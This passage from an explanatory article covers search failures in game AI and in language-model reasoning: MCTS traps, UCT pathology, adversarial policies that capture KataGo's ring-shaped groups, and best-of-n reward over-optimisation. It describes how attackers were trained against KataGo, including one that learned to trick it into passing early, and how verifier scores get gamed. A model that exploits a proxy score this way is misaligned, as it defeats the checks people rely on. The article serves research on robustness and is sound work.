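Simulations can also give credit to the wrong move. *MCTS with Dynamic Depth Minimax*, by Ji and Thielscher, gives an example in which White can checkmate immediately by moving a rook to e8. A simulation might move the rook to e2 instead, have Black reply with an irrelevant knight move, and then deliver the same checkmate. UCT counts this as a win for the move to e2, even though Black could have defended instead of moving the knight.

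In *Game-Tree Properties and MCTS Performance*, Finnsson and Björnsson call a move "optimistic" if it looks excellent until the opponent finds the one good reply. They built a position in a variant of Breakthrough, a game where pawns race to the far side of the board. White could win by advancing a pawn in the middle, but each side also had an optimistic move on the edge. With one middle pawn per side, MCTS found a winning move every time after generating 500,000 positions. With four, it needed about 25 million. With six, it still chose a wrong move in 991 of 1,000 searches after 50 million positions, usually by blocking Black's optimistic move, which was not a real threat.

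Learned evaluators reduce the problem considerably. Baier and Winands (2018), in *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids with State Evaluations*, note that AlphaZero's network seems to avoid traps surprisingly well on its own, but they consider MCTS more prone to traps than alpha-beta search with any evaluator. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, describe a game between Stockfish 12 and Leela Chess Zero in which Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves after examining more than a million positions. Zhou and Riis expect that an alpha-beta search would find the mate almost instantly. Leela's network gave the correct first move a prior of 16.5%, the second highest, so neglect of that move probably doesn't explain the failure.

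The delay can be far longer in the worst case. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, analysed a chain of decisions in which the program can either stop or continue. Stopping at once gives a reward of almost 1, each later stop gives a little less, and only continuing to the very end gives 1. Almost all the rewards the search finds therefore favour stopping early. For a 20-step chain, with AlphaZero's selection formula, equal priors and an exploration constant of 4, their formula implies that the search needs at least 2<sup>256</sup> simulations, or about 10<sup>77</sup>, to reach the end for the first time. Their published figure of 10<sup>200</sup> doesn't follow from the formula. The complete tree has only about two million positions. The result doesn't apply to programs that avoid revisiting finished lines, if each stop ends the game.

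### Games that punish every mistake

A slow search may make the same mistake however many simulations it runs, so it isn't necessarily pathological. Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether UCT can choose well at first and then choose worse with more simulations.

To find out, they invented critical win-loss games, in which every position is a win for one player or the other. Every move from a losing position loses. From a winning position, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, the critical rate. When γ is 0, every move from a winning position keeps the win, and when γ is 1, only one does. The rate is the same for both players.

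The computer builds the tree from the root down, so every position's true value is available without searching, and it only has to create the positions that UCT visits. The games can therefore be much larger than Pearl's board-splitting game, where a position's value depends on all the squares below it.

Nguyen and Ramanujan also measured the critical rate in chess. They generated games in which both sides either moved at random or chose at random among Stockfish's top three moves. For each style of play, they collected about 20,000 positions at 10 plies into the game and another 20,000 or so at 36 plies. They used a 20-ply Stockfish search to determine which side was winning, and 19-ply searches to find which moves reversed that. The rate was above 0.9 in about 40% to 50% of the positions. At 36 plies, most positions had a rate either below 0.1 or above 0.9.

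These figures probably overstate how unforgiving chess is. The method ignores draws and treats the side with the higher score as winning, so a move that changes the score from +0.1 to −0.1 counts as turning a win into a loss, even though both positions may be draws with good play.

The main experiment used games 50 moves deep in which the player to move at the root was winning. The evaluation function gave each position a score drawn at random from those that Stockfish had given, without any search, to winning or losing chess positions. Nguyen and Ramanujan varied the critical rate, the number of moves per position, the source of the scores and UCT's exploration constant. For each combination, they generated 500 games and ran UCT with 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulations. They divided the decision accuracy at each number of simulations by the accuracy at 10, so a result below 1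 meant that the additional simulations had made decisions less accurate.

| Critical rate | Effect of more simulations |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Worse decisions in every setting |
| 0.9 | Worse decisions mainly with many moves per position and strong exploration |
| 0.5 | Almost no pathology in any setting |

The result at a critical rate of 1 also held in games 200 and 2,000 moves deep, and with scores from a program for the board game Othello. Alpha-beta search was pathological in these games too, especially at rates of 0.7 or more. This fits the earlier finding that local similarity protects against pathology, because moves from the same position often have opposite values when the critical rate is high. The pathology occurred even though the evaluation function had many distinct values, which earlier studies had found to help.

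The random scores may have contributed to it, because their errors are independent of one another, unlike those of most real evaluation functions.

### Worse decisions from perfect evaluations

UCT can become pathological even without any evaluation errors. Nguyen and Ramanujan's main theorem covers games with a critical rate of 1 and a search of *N* simulations. It states that UCT will be pathological, even if it knows the true value of every position it visits, whenever the exploration constant satisfies

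$$
c\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2\ln N}}
$$

Minimax can't fail in this way, since exact values at the leaves give an exact value at the root.

With such a large constant, the exploration bonus outweighs any difference between the averages, so UCT always takes the move with the fewest visits and fills the tree level by level. A move's average then depends on the share of winning positions among all the positions below it, including many that sensible players would never reach.

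To see what happens to that share, let *f* be the proportion of positions at one level, with the opponent to move, that the opponent is winning. Let *k* be the proportion of a winning player's moves that keep the win. With *b* moves per position,

$$
k=1-\gamma\left(1-\frac{1}{b}\right)
$$

which is 0.5 for two moves and a critical rate of 1. After the opponent moves, the opponent is winning a proportion *kf* of the positions. The program is winning the other 1 − *kf*, and a proportion *k* of its moves from those positions keep the win. Two plies later, the opponent's share is therefore

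$$
f_{\text{next}}=1-k(1-kf)=k^2f+1-k
$$

The wrong move at the root leaves the opponent winning, so *f* starts at 1. The right move leaves the opponent losing, so *f* starts at 0.

| Plies after the program's move | Opponent's share after the wrong move | Opponent's share after the right move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.672 | 0.656 |
| Limit | 0.667 | 0.667 |

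The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size every two plies, and both columns approach 1/(1 + *k*). Starting from a win, the share after 2*d* plies is

$$
f_{2d}=k^{2d}+\frac{1-k^{2d}}{1+k}
$$

The formula printed in the paper has 2*d* + 2 as the second exponent. That would make the share at depth 0 equal to 2 − *k*, or 1.5 in this example, which is impossible. The limit is the same, so the mistake doesn't affect the theorem's argument.

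Even a tiny gap between the two moves' averages would be enough to identify the right move if nothing else varied. In this example, each full level has exactly one more win for the program after the right move than after the wrong one, no matter how large the level is. But a search usually stops partway through a level, and chance decides which positions it has visited there. If it stops when the last level is half full, with 23 positions examined below each move, the right move has the better average more than 99% of the time. This falls to roughly 79% with about 1,500 positions and to 56% with about 98,000, which is not much better than guessing.

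The same arithmetic suggests why a critical rate of 0.5 does so little harm. At that rate, with two moves per position, each level multiplies the right move's expected lead in winning positions by 1.5. Each level multiplies the total effect of independent evaluation errors by only about 1.41, the square root of 2. At a rate of 0.9, the lead is multiplied by only 1.1, so the effect of the errors eventually far exceeds it.

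The theorem requires far more exploration than a practical program would use. For 1,000 simulations, the exploration constant must be at least about 8,500, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues got their best chess results with 0.4. The experiments often showed pathology at much lower values, so the theorem's threshold is probably too high. But when Nguyen and Ramanujan gave UCT perfect evaluations in very deep games, the pathology again appeared with strong exploration.

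They found few signs that UCT gets worse with more simulations in Pearl's game, where deeper minimax search leads to worse decisions. They tested games of 20 moves with two choices per position and games of eight moves with five choices, and UCT's accuracy stayed about the same or improved as simulations increased. They concluded that UCT's pathology needs larger games with a more intricate structure, and left open whether it occurs in practice. They recommend that anyone using UCT plot its performance against the number of simulations before relying on it.

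### Adding minimax to the simulations

Replacing averages with minimax values would stop good results from outweighing a refutation, but Ramanujan and colleagues warn that this tends to be brittle. If the values come from random playouts, one unlucky result could make a good move look lost. Most hybrids therefore keep the averages and use minimax only where it can add reliable information.

One such method, MCTS-Solver, keeps proven results separate from averages. If the opponent has a winning reply to a move, the program marks the move as a proven loss, however good its average is. If all the opponent's replies lose, the move is a proven win. The search still has to find the end of the game before it can prove anything. Baier and Winands, in *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids*, added short minimax searches to help with this, in three different places:

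- During playouts, minimax takes forced wins and avoids forced losses, and the program moves at random if it finds neither.
- During selection, it checks the moves from a position once that position has had a set number of visits.
- During backup, it runs when the search has found a lost position and tries to prove that the alternatives lose as well.

Ramanujan and colleagues found that, in a typical grandmaster position, playouts between two players who each searched two plies ranked the moves almost the same way as an eight-ply search. Random playouts ranked them much less accurately. *Exploring Explainable Multi-agent MCTS-minimax Hybrids in Board Game Using Process Mining* (Qian, Miller and Zhao, 2025) also uses shallow minimax in playouts, in a version of checkers with three players on each side.

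Ji and Thielscher tested the selection method against MCTS-Solver, with one second per move and no evaluation function. The table shows the hybrid's win percentage. Catch the Lion is a small version of Japanese chess.

| Minimax depth | Catch the Lion | Breakthrough | Connect-4 | Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.9 | 60.8 | 49.5 | 55.6 |
| 2 | 93.7 | 72.5 | 51.3 | 43.0 |
| 3 | 94.2 | 71.0 | 56.2 | 44.8 |
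| 4 | 93.4 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 38.0 |
| 6 | 87.6 | 14.0 | 31.4 | 20.2 |
| 8 | 31.4 | 13.0 | 17.3 | 9.3 |

The hybrid gained most in Catch the Lion, where Baier and Winands had found the most traps, and least in Othello, where traps appear only near the end of the game. Deeper minimax searches took time that the program could have spent on simulations, so the decline at greater depths isn't evidence of lookahead pathology.

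Ji and Thielscher also varied the minimax depth during the game, searching deeper where decisive lines were more likely. In Connect-4, one version that based the depth on the number of available moves won 59.6% of its games against the best fixed depth. But most of the dozens of combinations of rules and settings they tried gave no clear improvement, so some of the best results may be due to chance.

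With an evaluation function, minimax can also guide the search when it finds no win or loss. One hybrid in Baier and Winands's 2018 tests runs a short minimax search from a position and records the result as if it came from earlier simulations. For example, a minimax value of 0.6 with a weight of 100 counts as 60 wins in 100 visits. These added visits steer the early simulations, and later results gradually outweigh them. This was the strongest hybrid tested in Othello, Breakthrough and Catch the Lion, and in Breakthrough it also beat a well-tuned alpha-beta program.

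Avoiding traps may not be the main reason such combinations work. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (2014) describes a method that stores a minimax value beside each average and uses both. Its inventors designed it to deal with traps, but it didn't solve endgames any faster in the board game Lines of Action. They also couldn't construct a position to show it avoiding a trap in Breakthrough, where better playouts already handled the traps. They think the method helps because the minimax values add short-term tactics to the long-term information from playouts.

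## KataGo and the encircled groups it misjudges

Beginners at Go soon learn to read a ladder. One player threatens to capture a stone, and the other can save it only by adding a stone next to it. This repeats diagonally across the board, sometimes for dozens of moves. The defender loses the chased stones if the ladder runs into the edge or an enemy stone, but escapes if it reaches a friendly stone, usually leaving the attacker with a badly damaged position. Following a ladder takes little search because nearly every move is forced, but the outcome depends on stones at the far side of the board. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, report that neural-network programs often get ladders wrong, especially early in training, and sometimes even with thousands of simulations per move. KataGo, a leading open-source program, avoids the problem with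 a hand-written routine that works out ladders and passes the result to the network.

A more famous failure came in March 2016, in the fourth game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Lee came back to win, and AlphaGo kept playing badly for some time after the turning point. AlphaGo won the other four games, and one loss can't show whether the value network, the priors or the averaging was at fault.

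The weakness that Wang and colleagues found in KataGo is much better evidence of a blind spot, because an opponent can trigger it almost at will.

### How KataGo loses the ring

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Players score for their stones and the territory they surround, so losing a large group late in the game usually decides the result.

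The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker builds a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group.
2. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from the outside.
3. The attacker takes away the ring's remaining liberties before KataGo defends it.

KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it or breaking through the stones outside. In one typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The attacker started the small group at move 20, began the encirclement at move 74 and made the ring impossible to save at move 189. Until then, KataGo could have saved it with moves that even a player with a few months' experience might have found. KataGo's estimate usually stayed above 99% until late in the game, and often collapsed only one move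 before the capture.

The mistake depends on the ring being closed. Wang and colleagues broke rings by changing one or two stones, without changing who was ahead, which groups were safe or what the best move was. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the closed and broken versions very differently. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggests that information travels around the ring inside the network and back to its starting point, so the network counts the same liberties several times and rates the group as very safe. This is still a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on closed and broken rings and found large differences in a few channels of layer 26. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels.

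### Training a weak player that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues found the attack by training a second program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker started with random weights and learned only from its own moves. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which drew KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy network instead of assuming that KataGo would play like the attacker. The attacker had to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but it didn't need access to the network's weights.

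A random player would almost never beat a strong version of KataGo, so the attacker first faced an early version without search. Once it was winning often enough, it moved on to a stronger version. After reaching the strongest network, it faced more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move. (A visit is one simulation.)

In the first training run, the attacker learned instead to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, which discovered the ring. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and less than 2% as many games.

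The attacker is a poor Go player. On a public server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice level, and a novice among the researchers beat it. KataGo beats professionals, so the attacker's wins must come from a specific weakness in KataGo.

The attack also became harder for search to detect during training. After about 220 million training steps, the attacker was trapping large groups of various shapes, but it lost nearly every game when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It switched mainly to rings at around 270 million steps and still struggled against search until nearly 500 million. By then, it had begun to create positions in which the ring was lost several moves before the capture. Wang and colleagues think this delay was the main reason it started to beat programs that search.

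### Results with more search and against other programs

The table shows how the finished attacker did against KataGo's strongest network of the time. The attacker always used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already stronger than any human at about 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two percentages come from only 50 games each and could easily be off by 10 points, but the attacker clearly still wins more often than not.

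Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo program available on the same server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs with AlphaZero-style training. These rates are low, but the attacker's search was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of its opponent's, and even the best human players almost never beat either program. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other people have used the attack against several more programs.

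### Why the error survives the search

The ring changes KataGo's choice of move because the network's error disappears after a move that saves it. Suppose KataGo has one last chance to save the ring, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win:

| KataGo's move | True value | Network's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Save the ring | +1 | +0.98 |
| Take territory elsewhere | −1 | +0.99 |

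The numbers are invented to illustrate the problem. If the ring already looks safe to the network, defending it looks slightly wasteful. Below the second move, the search reaches thousands of positions that all contain the same doomed ring, and the network overrates nearly all of them. The search gets reliable evidence against that move only from lines that come close to the capture.

Averaging can't remove an error like this. If each leaf's error has standard deviation σ and any two errors have correlation ρ, then the error in the average of *n* leaves has standard deviation

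$$
\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}
$$

With σ at 0.3 and 10,000 independent leaves, this is 0.003. If the correlation is 0.9, it is about 0.28, and adding more leaves will barely reduce it.

Local similarity usually protects a search against lookahead pathology, but this requires neighbouring positions to have independent errors as well as similar true values. Positions with the same ring have similar errors too, so KataGo repeats its mistake when it evaluates the neighbours. Its results still improve with more search, though very slowly, so this isn't lookahead pathology.

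The policy network can slow the search down further by giving the refuting move a low prior. Under AlphaZero's selection formula, an unvisited move with prior *P* gets an exploration bonus of $cP\sqrt{N}$ after *N* visits to the position. The search first tries the move when this bonus makes up for the gap between its starting value and the average of the leading move. Ignoring the leading move's own small bonus, that happens after about

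$$
N\approx\left(\frac{\text{gap}}{c\,P}\right)^2
$$

visits. For a gap of 0.5, *c* = 1.5 and a prior of 0.001, this is roughly 111,000. Making the prior ten times smaller makes the wait 100 times longer, or about 11 million visits.

A single visit to the refuting move is rarely enough, because the ring is still on the board afterward and the network probably still rates it as safe, so the move still looks bad. If the gap in estimated value between this move and the preferred one stays the same, the *k*th visit comes after *k*<sup>2</sup> times as many visits to the position as the first. For a move with a prior of 0.001, the tenth visit comes after about 11 million visits to the position.

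These calculations illustrate the formula and don't measure KataGo's behaviour in the lost games. KataGo starts an unvisited move at the average value of the position before it, minus a penalty, so the gap may be well below 0.5. With a gap of 0.2, the move would get its first visit after about 18,000 visits to other moves. If the network rates KataGo as winning whatever the attacker plays, the gap may almost vanish, and the search then divides its visits roughly in proportion to the priors.

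Even then, the search spends very few simulations on long refutations. Suppose the attacker needs four accurate moves, each with a prior of 5%, and KataGo's replies are all forced. Only about one simulation in 160,000 would follow the whole line. With a fifth such move, it would be one in 3.2 million.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) also report that ring attacks work best when KataGo searches little around the ring. When Pelrine repeated one of their attacks, his final threat against the ring was also a natural move for another purpose. He suspects that this made KataGo less likely to examine what would happen to the ring.

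### Positions that more search does solve

Extra search corrects some of these mistakes. Wang and colleagues chose ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each where it could still have won. They then let it search those positions for longer.

| Visits | Positions with a winning move ranked first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
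| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

These positions came from an earlier attacker that had trained against KataGo at no more than 256 visits. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that the finished attacker had won against KataGo at a million visits. KataGo still chose a losing move in those positions after a billion visits.

The finished attacker seems to have learned to set up captures that KataGo must look further ahead to see. Wang and colleagues compared 25 wins by the earlier attacker with 25 by the finished attacker against KataGo at ten million visits. The average distance between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself rose from 6.4 moves to 8.4.

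The blind spot therefore also creates a horizon problem. Because the network misjudges rings, the search has to look ahead almost to the capture, whereas a shallow search would be enough if the network evaluated them correctly. An opponent can counter deeper search by delaying the capture.

### Training against known attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions that Wu had hand-picked. This worked against the original attacker, which by May 2023 won only 5.9% of its games when KataGo didn't search and none of 400 when KataGo used 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the updated networks, and it won 47% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

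Tseng and colleagues continued this contest with later KataGo networks and tested two other defences. For each defence they trained new attackers, with these results:

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's or other defender's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Same network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
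| Same network | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| More attack positions in training, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| Same network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 4,096 | 59% |
| Same network | Same attack | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same network | "Atari" attack, with an elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
| Same network | Same attack | 4,096 | 4% |
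| Transformer instead of a convolutional network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 network mostly resisted the attacks it had been trained against, but it lost to a new variant. In February 2024, KataGo's developers had added positions from the two attacks on the December network to the training data. The earlier ring attack's win rate then fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack's fell from 91% to zero at 512. But Tseng and colleagues retrained an older attacker with less than 1% of the computing that had gone into the May network, and it beat that network with a larger ring.

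For the second defence, they repeatedly trained a copy of KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved copy. In each round, 18% of the copy's training games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. The copy learned to beat each attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits and continued to beat the earlier ones. However, *Beyond the Board* (2024), a shorter account of the research, points out that this robustness did not carry over to attackers the copy had not trained against.

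Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders, so fixing a known attack takes much less computing than finding a new one. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might remove the weakness completely.

The third defence tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board by combining information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge groups by a local rule that fails on large ones. A transformer can combine information from distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based Go program from scratch. The program played at roughly the level of the best humans when given 32,768 visits, but it had the same weakness.

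In one position on an 11-by-11 board, Black was winning, but the transformer program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning after 512 visits. Changing one stone to break the ring lowered this estimate to 1.7%. With the ring intact, searching for 2,048 visits lowered it to 6.5%, so more search could fix this case too.

The result makes convolution an unlikely cause, although a much deeper transformer might still do better. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play. A program that plays only against itself rarely encounters these rings, and both sides misjudge them in the same way, so neither learns to exploit the mistake.

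### Whether the weakness can be fixed

Some of the newer attacks depend much more on limited search. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life. The loss comes only a few moves after the mistake, and the attack quickly stops working above about 1,000 visits. A commenter on the forum version of *Beyond the Board* suggested that the gift and atari attacks look more like a horizon problem, with the collapse pushed too far ahead for the network to detect. Their sharp decline with more search supports this, whereas the best ring attacks still win often at 65,536 visits.

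Another commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the original attack, asked whether KataGo had one or two faults that training could remove, or endlessly many. The results so far fall between the two. Most of the reliable attacks are versions of the ring, so the fault seems fairly narrow. But KataGo needed new training examples for each version, whereas a person who knows how to defend against one can almost certainly defend against them all.

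Targeted training may also have made the attack harder for people to carry out. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce one ring attack against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. But with the larger ring, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

There seems to be no published test of KataGo's 2025 and 2026 networks against newly trained attackers, so it's unclear how well they would do. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues tested is from May 2024, the same month KataGo began releasing stronger networks with a larger design. According to the KataGo project's notes for version 1.16.5, released in 2026, its networks are still improving. Good results against the old attacks wouldn't settle the question, since KataGo's earlier networks also learned to beat those before losing to new ones.

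## Language models searched with a learned verifier

A language model can also search for an answer by writing several solutions, or several versions of each step, and having a second trained model, the verifier, score them. The verifier has the same role as KataGo's value network. Searching for the highest score tends to turn up solutions or steps that the verifier scores too highly, even when nobody is deliberately attacking it.

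### Reasoning steps as moves

In game terms, a position is the problem plus the reasoning so far, and a move is the next reasoning step. The language model proposes moves, as a policy network does, and the verifier evaluates the resulting positions.

The simplest method is best-of-*n* sampling. The model writes *n* complete solutions independently, and the program returns the one the verifier scores highest. Each solution is a leaf of the search tree, so the verifier evaluates only leaves.

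Beam search also scores unfinished solutions. In the version that Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested, the program keeps *b* partial solutions and considers *K* candidates at a time:

1. The model writes *K* versions of the first step.
2. The verifier scores them, and the program keeps the best *b*.
3. The model writes *K*/*b* continuations of each.
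4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has *b* finished solutions.

Tree search can return to partial solutions it left earlier. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) describes a form of MCTS in which the model finishes each new partial solution, the verifier scores the finished version, and the program passes that score back up the tree.

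There is no opponent, so the search maximizes value at every level. Nobody can list all the possible next steps, so the search covers only those the model writes. In chess, the rules determine the result of a finished game, but a finished solution may still be wrong, so the program has to rely on the verifier even at the end of a line.

*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) explains that a verifier for single steps is usually another language model with an extra output layer, trained on partial solutions labelled good or bad. This type is called a process reward model. An outcome value model instead estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer.

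### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose each candidate has a true quality *Q*, and its score is *Q* + *E*, where *E* is the verifier's error. If the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, a candidate with score *s* has an average true quality of

$$
E[Q\mid Q+E=s]=\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}\,s
$$

If both standard deviations are 1, this is *s*/2, so on average half of a high score is error. The largest of 100 standard normal values averages 2.51, and the scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the best of 100 candidates has an expected score of 3.55 but an expected true quality of only 1.77. The same bias lowered the values in the rook endgame, where the search picked the smaller of two noisy numbers.

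| Candidates | Score of the winner | Its true quality | Its true quality with rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With normal errors, more candidates always help, although the winner's score exaggerates the improvement. The last column also assumes that one candidate in 1,000 has a feature that adds an enormous amount to its score regardless of its quality. These amounts vary so much that the candidate with the largest one wins. Among 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one has this feature, in which case the winner is no better than average.

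The example is a crude version of a heavy-tailed error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines a heavy-tailed distribution in the usual way, as one whose tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. With such errors, a very high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from high quality, so true quality can fall back towards the average as *n* grows.

### Best-of-n beyond its peak

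Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2022 that using an imperfect reward model to choose among more of a language model's answers eventually lowered the true quality of the chosen answers. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

In a more recent experiment, Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to 512 answers per question. They also tried a remedy called pessimistic scoring, which lowers the scores of unusual answers. A small network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. It does this badly on unusual ones, so its error shows where the reward model is likely to be unreliable. The program then ranks answers by

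$$
\hat r_{\text{pess}}=\hat r-\lambda\alpha
$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, α is the small network's error and λ sets the size of the penalty. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first at the best *n* and then at 512.

| Questions | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
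| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, the dataset the small network was trained on, but less of it on MATH-500. Ranking by the penalty alone, which amounts to choosing the most typical answer, worked better on two of the three sets than any ranking that used the reward model, so the reward model's scores made the selection worse there.

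Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-n can get worse once *n* passes a certain threshold. They also proved that their own method, which limits how far the choice can depart from what the model would normally write, doesn't get worse as *n* grows. In their GSM8K tests, their method's accuracy kept rising or levelled off, while best-of-n's fell.

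No such method can fully make up for a bad verifier. Huang and colleagues also showed that for any method that only samples and scores answers, there are cases where it falls short of the ideal by at least

$$
\frac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}
$$

Here ε² is the verifier's mean squared error, and *C* is large when the model rarely writes the ideal answers. If there is one ideal answer and the model writes it 1% of the time, *C* is 100. A typical error of only 0.04 can then cause a loss of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

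A simpler remedy is to stop adding candidates at the peak. Let *r(u)* be the average true quality of answers whose score is at percentile *u*, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Best-of-n then gives an expected quality of

$$
\int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du
$$

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) uses this to calculate the best *n* from a sample of answers with known true quality. As *n* grows, expected quality has at most one turning point when quality rises with the score and then falls near the top. The paper states this for any *r*, which is too broad, because expected quality can peak twice if quality rises and falls twice along the score scale.

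In one test, the verifier was wrong only about the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more candidates, a tuned method that favoured high scores without always choosing the highest gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. The tuning needs some reliable judgements of quality, which may be expensive.

Using several verifiers doesn't necessarily help, because they make many of the same mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote made accepted answers less reliable on MATH-500, though not on the science questions in GPQA, because it increased wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones.

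*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) traces some of these errors to the training data. Even a wrong solution often has many correct steps before its first mistake, so the data contain more good steps than bad ones. Verifiers trained on them often give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong. This blind spot resembles KataGo's misjudgement of rings, and a larger set of candidates is more likely to include such a step.

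Selecting answers by the model's own confidence can fail in the same way. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that choosing the answer with the highest average confidence caused OSS-20B's accuracy to rise at first as the number of samples grew, and then to fall sharply.

### How pruning adds a horizon

Beam search discards unfinished solutions, which adds a horizon problem. Suppose the right way to solve an equation begins with a substitution that makes it longer, while a wrong attempt begins with a simplification. The verifier may score the simplification higher after one step, even if it would rank the two finished solutions correctly. Beam search then drops the substitution and can't go back to it.

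Cinquin and colleagues measured how well one verifier's scores for unfinished solutions correlated with whether the final answer was correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but only 0.37 ten steps earlier.

The risk also accumulates. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analysed a search that keeps one partial solution at a time. If it has at least a probability δ<sub>*t*</sub> of losing every usable line at step *t*, then its chance of getting through *T* steps is at most

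$$
\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\delta_t)
$$

If each of 20 steps has a 5% risk of discarding every good partial solution, the chance that a good one survives all 20 is 36%. Keeping more partial solutions at each step lowers the risk, because the good ones are then lost only if several bad ones outscore all of them. But *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that pruning is safe only with a sound test of partial solutions, which learned verifiers generally don't provide.

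Mild pruning can still work well. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), a verifier scored 64 first steps and the program continued only the best 16. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly, while computation fell to less than 30% of the original. This method prunes only once and keeps a quarter of the candidates, so the risk of discarding a good candidate does not build up over many steps.

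### Search against plain sampling

Yu, Li and Wang compared beam search with plain repeated sampling, using the 7-billion-parameter models Mistral and DeepSeekMath. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of up to 32 finished solutions was correct.

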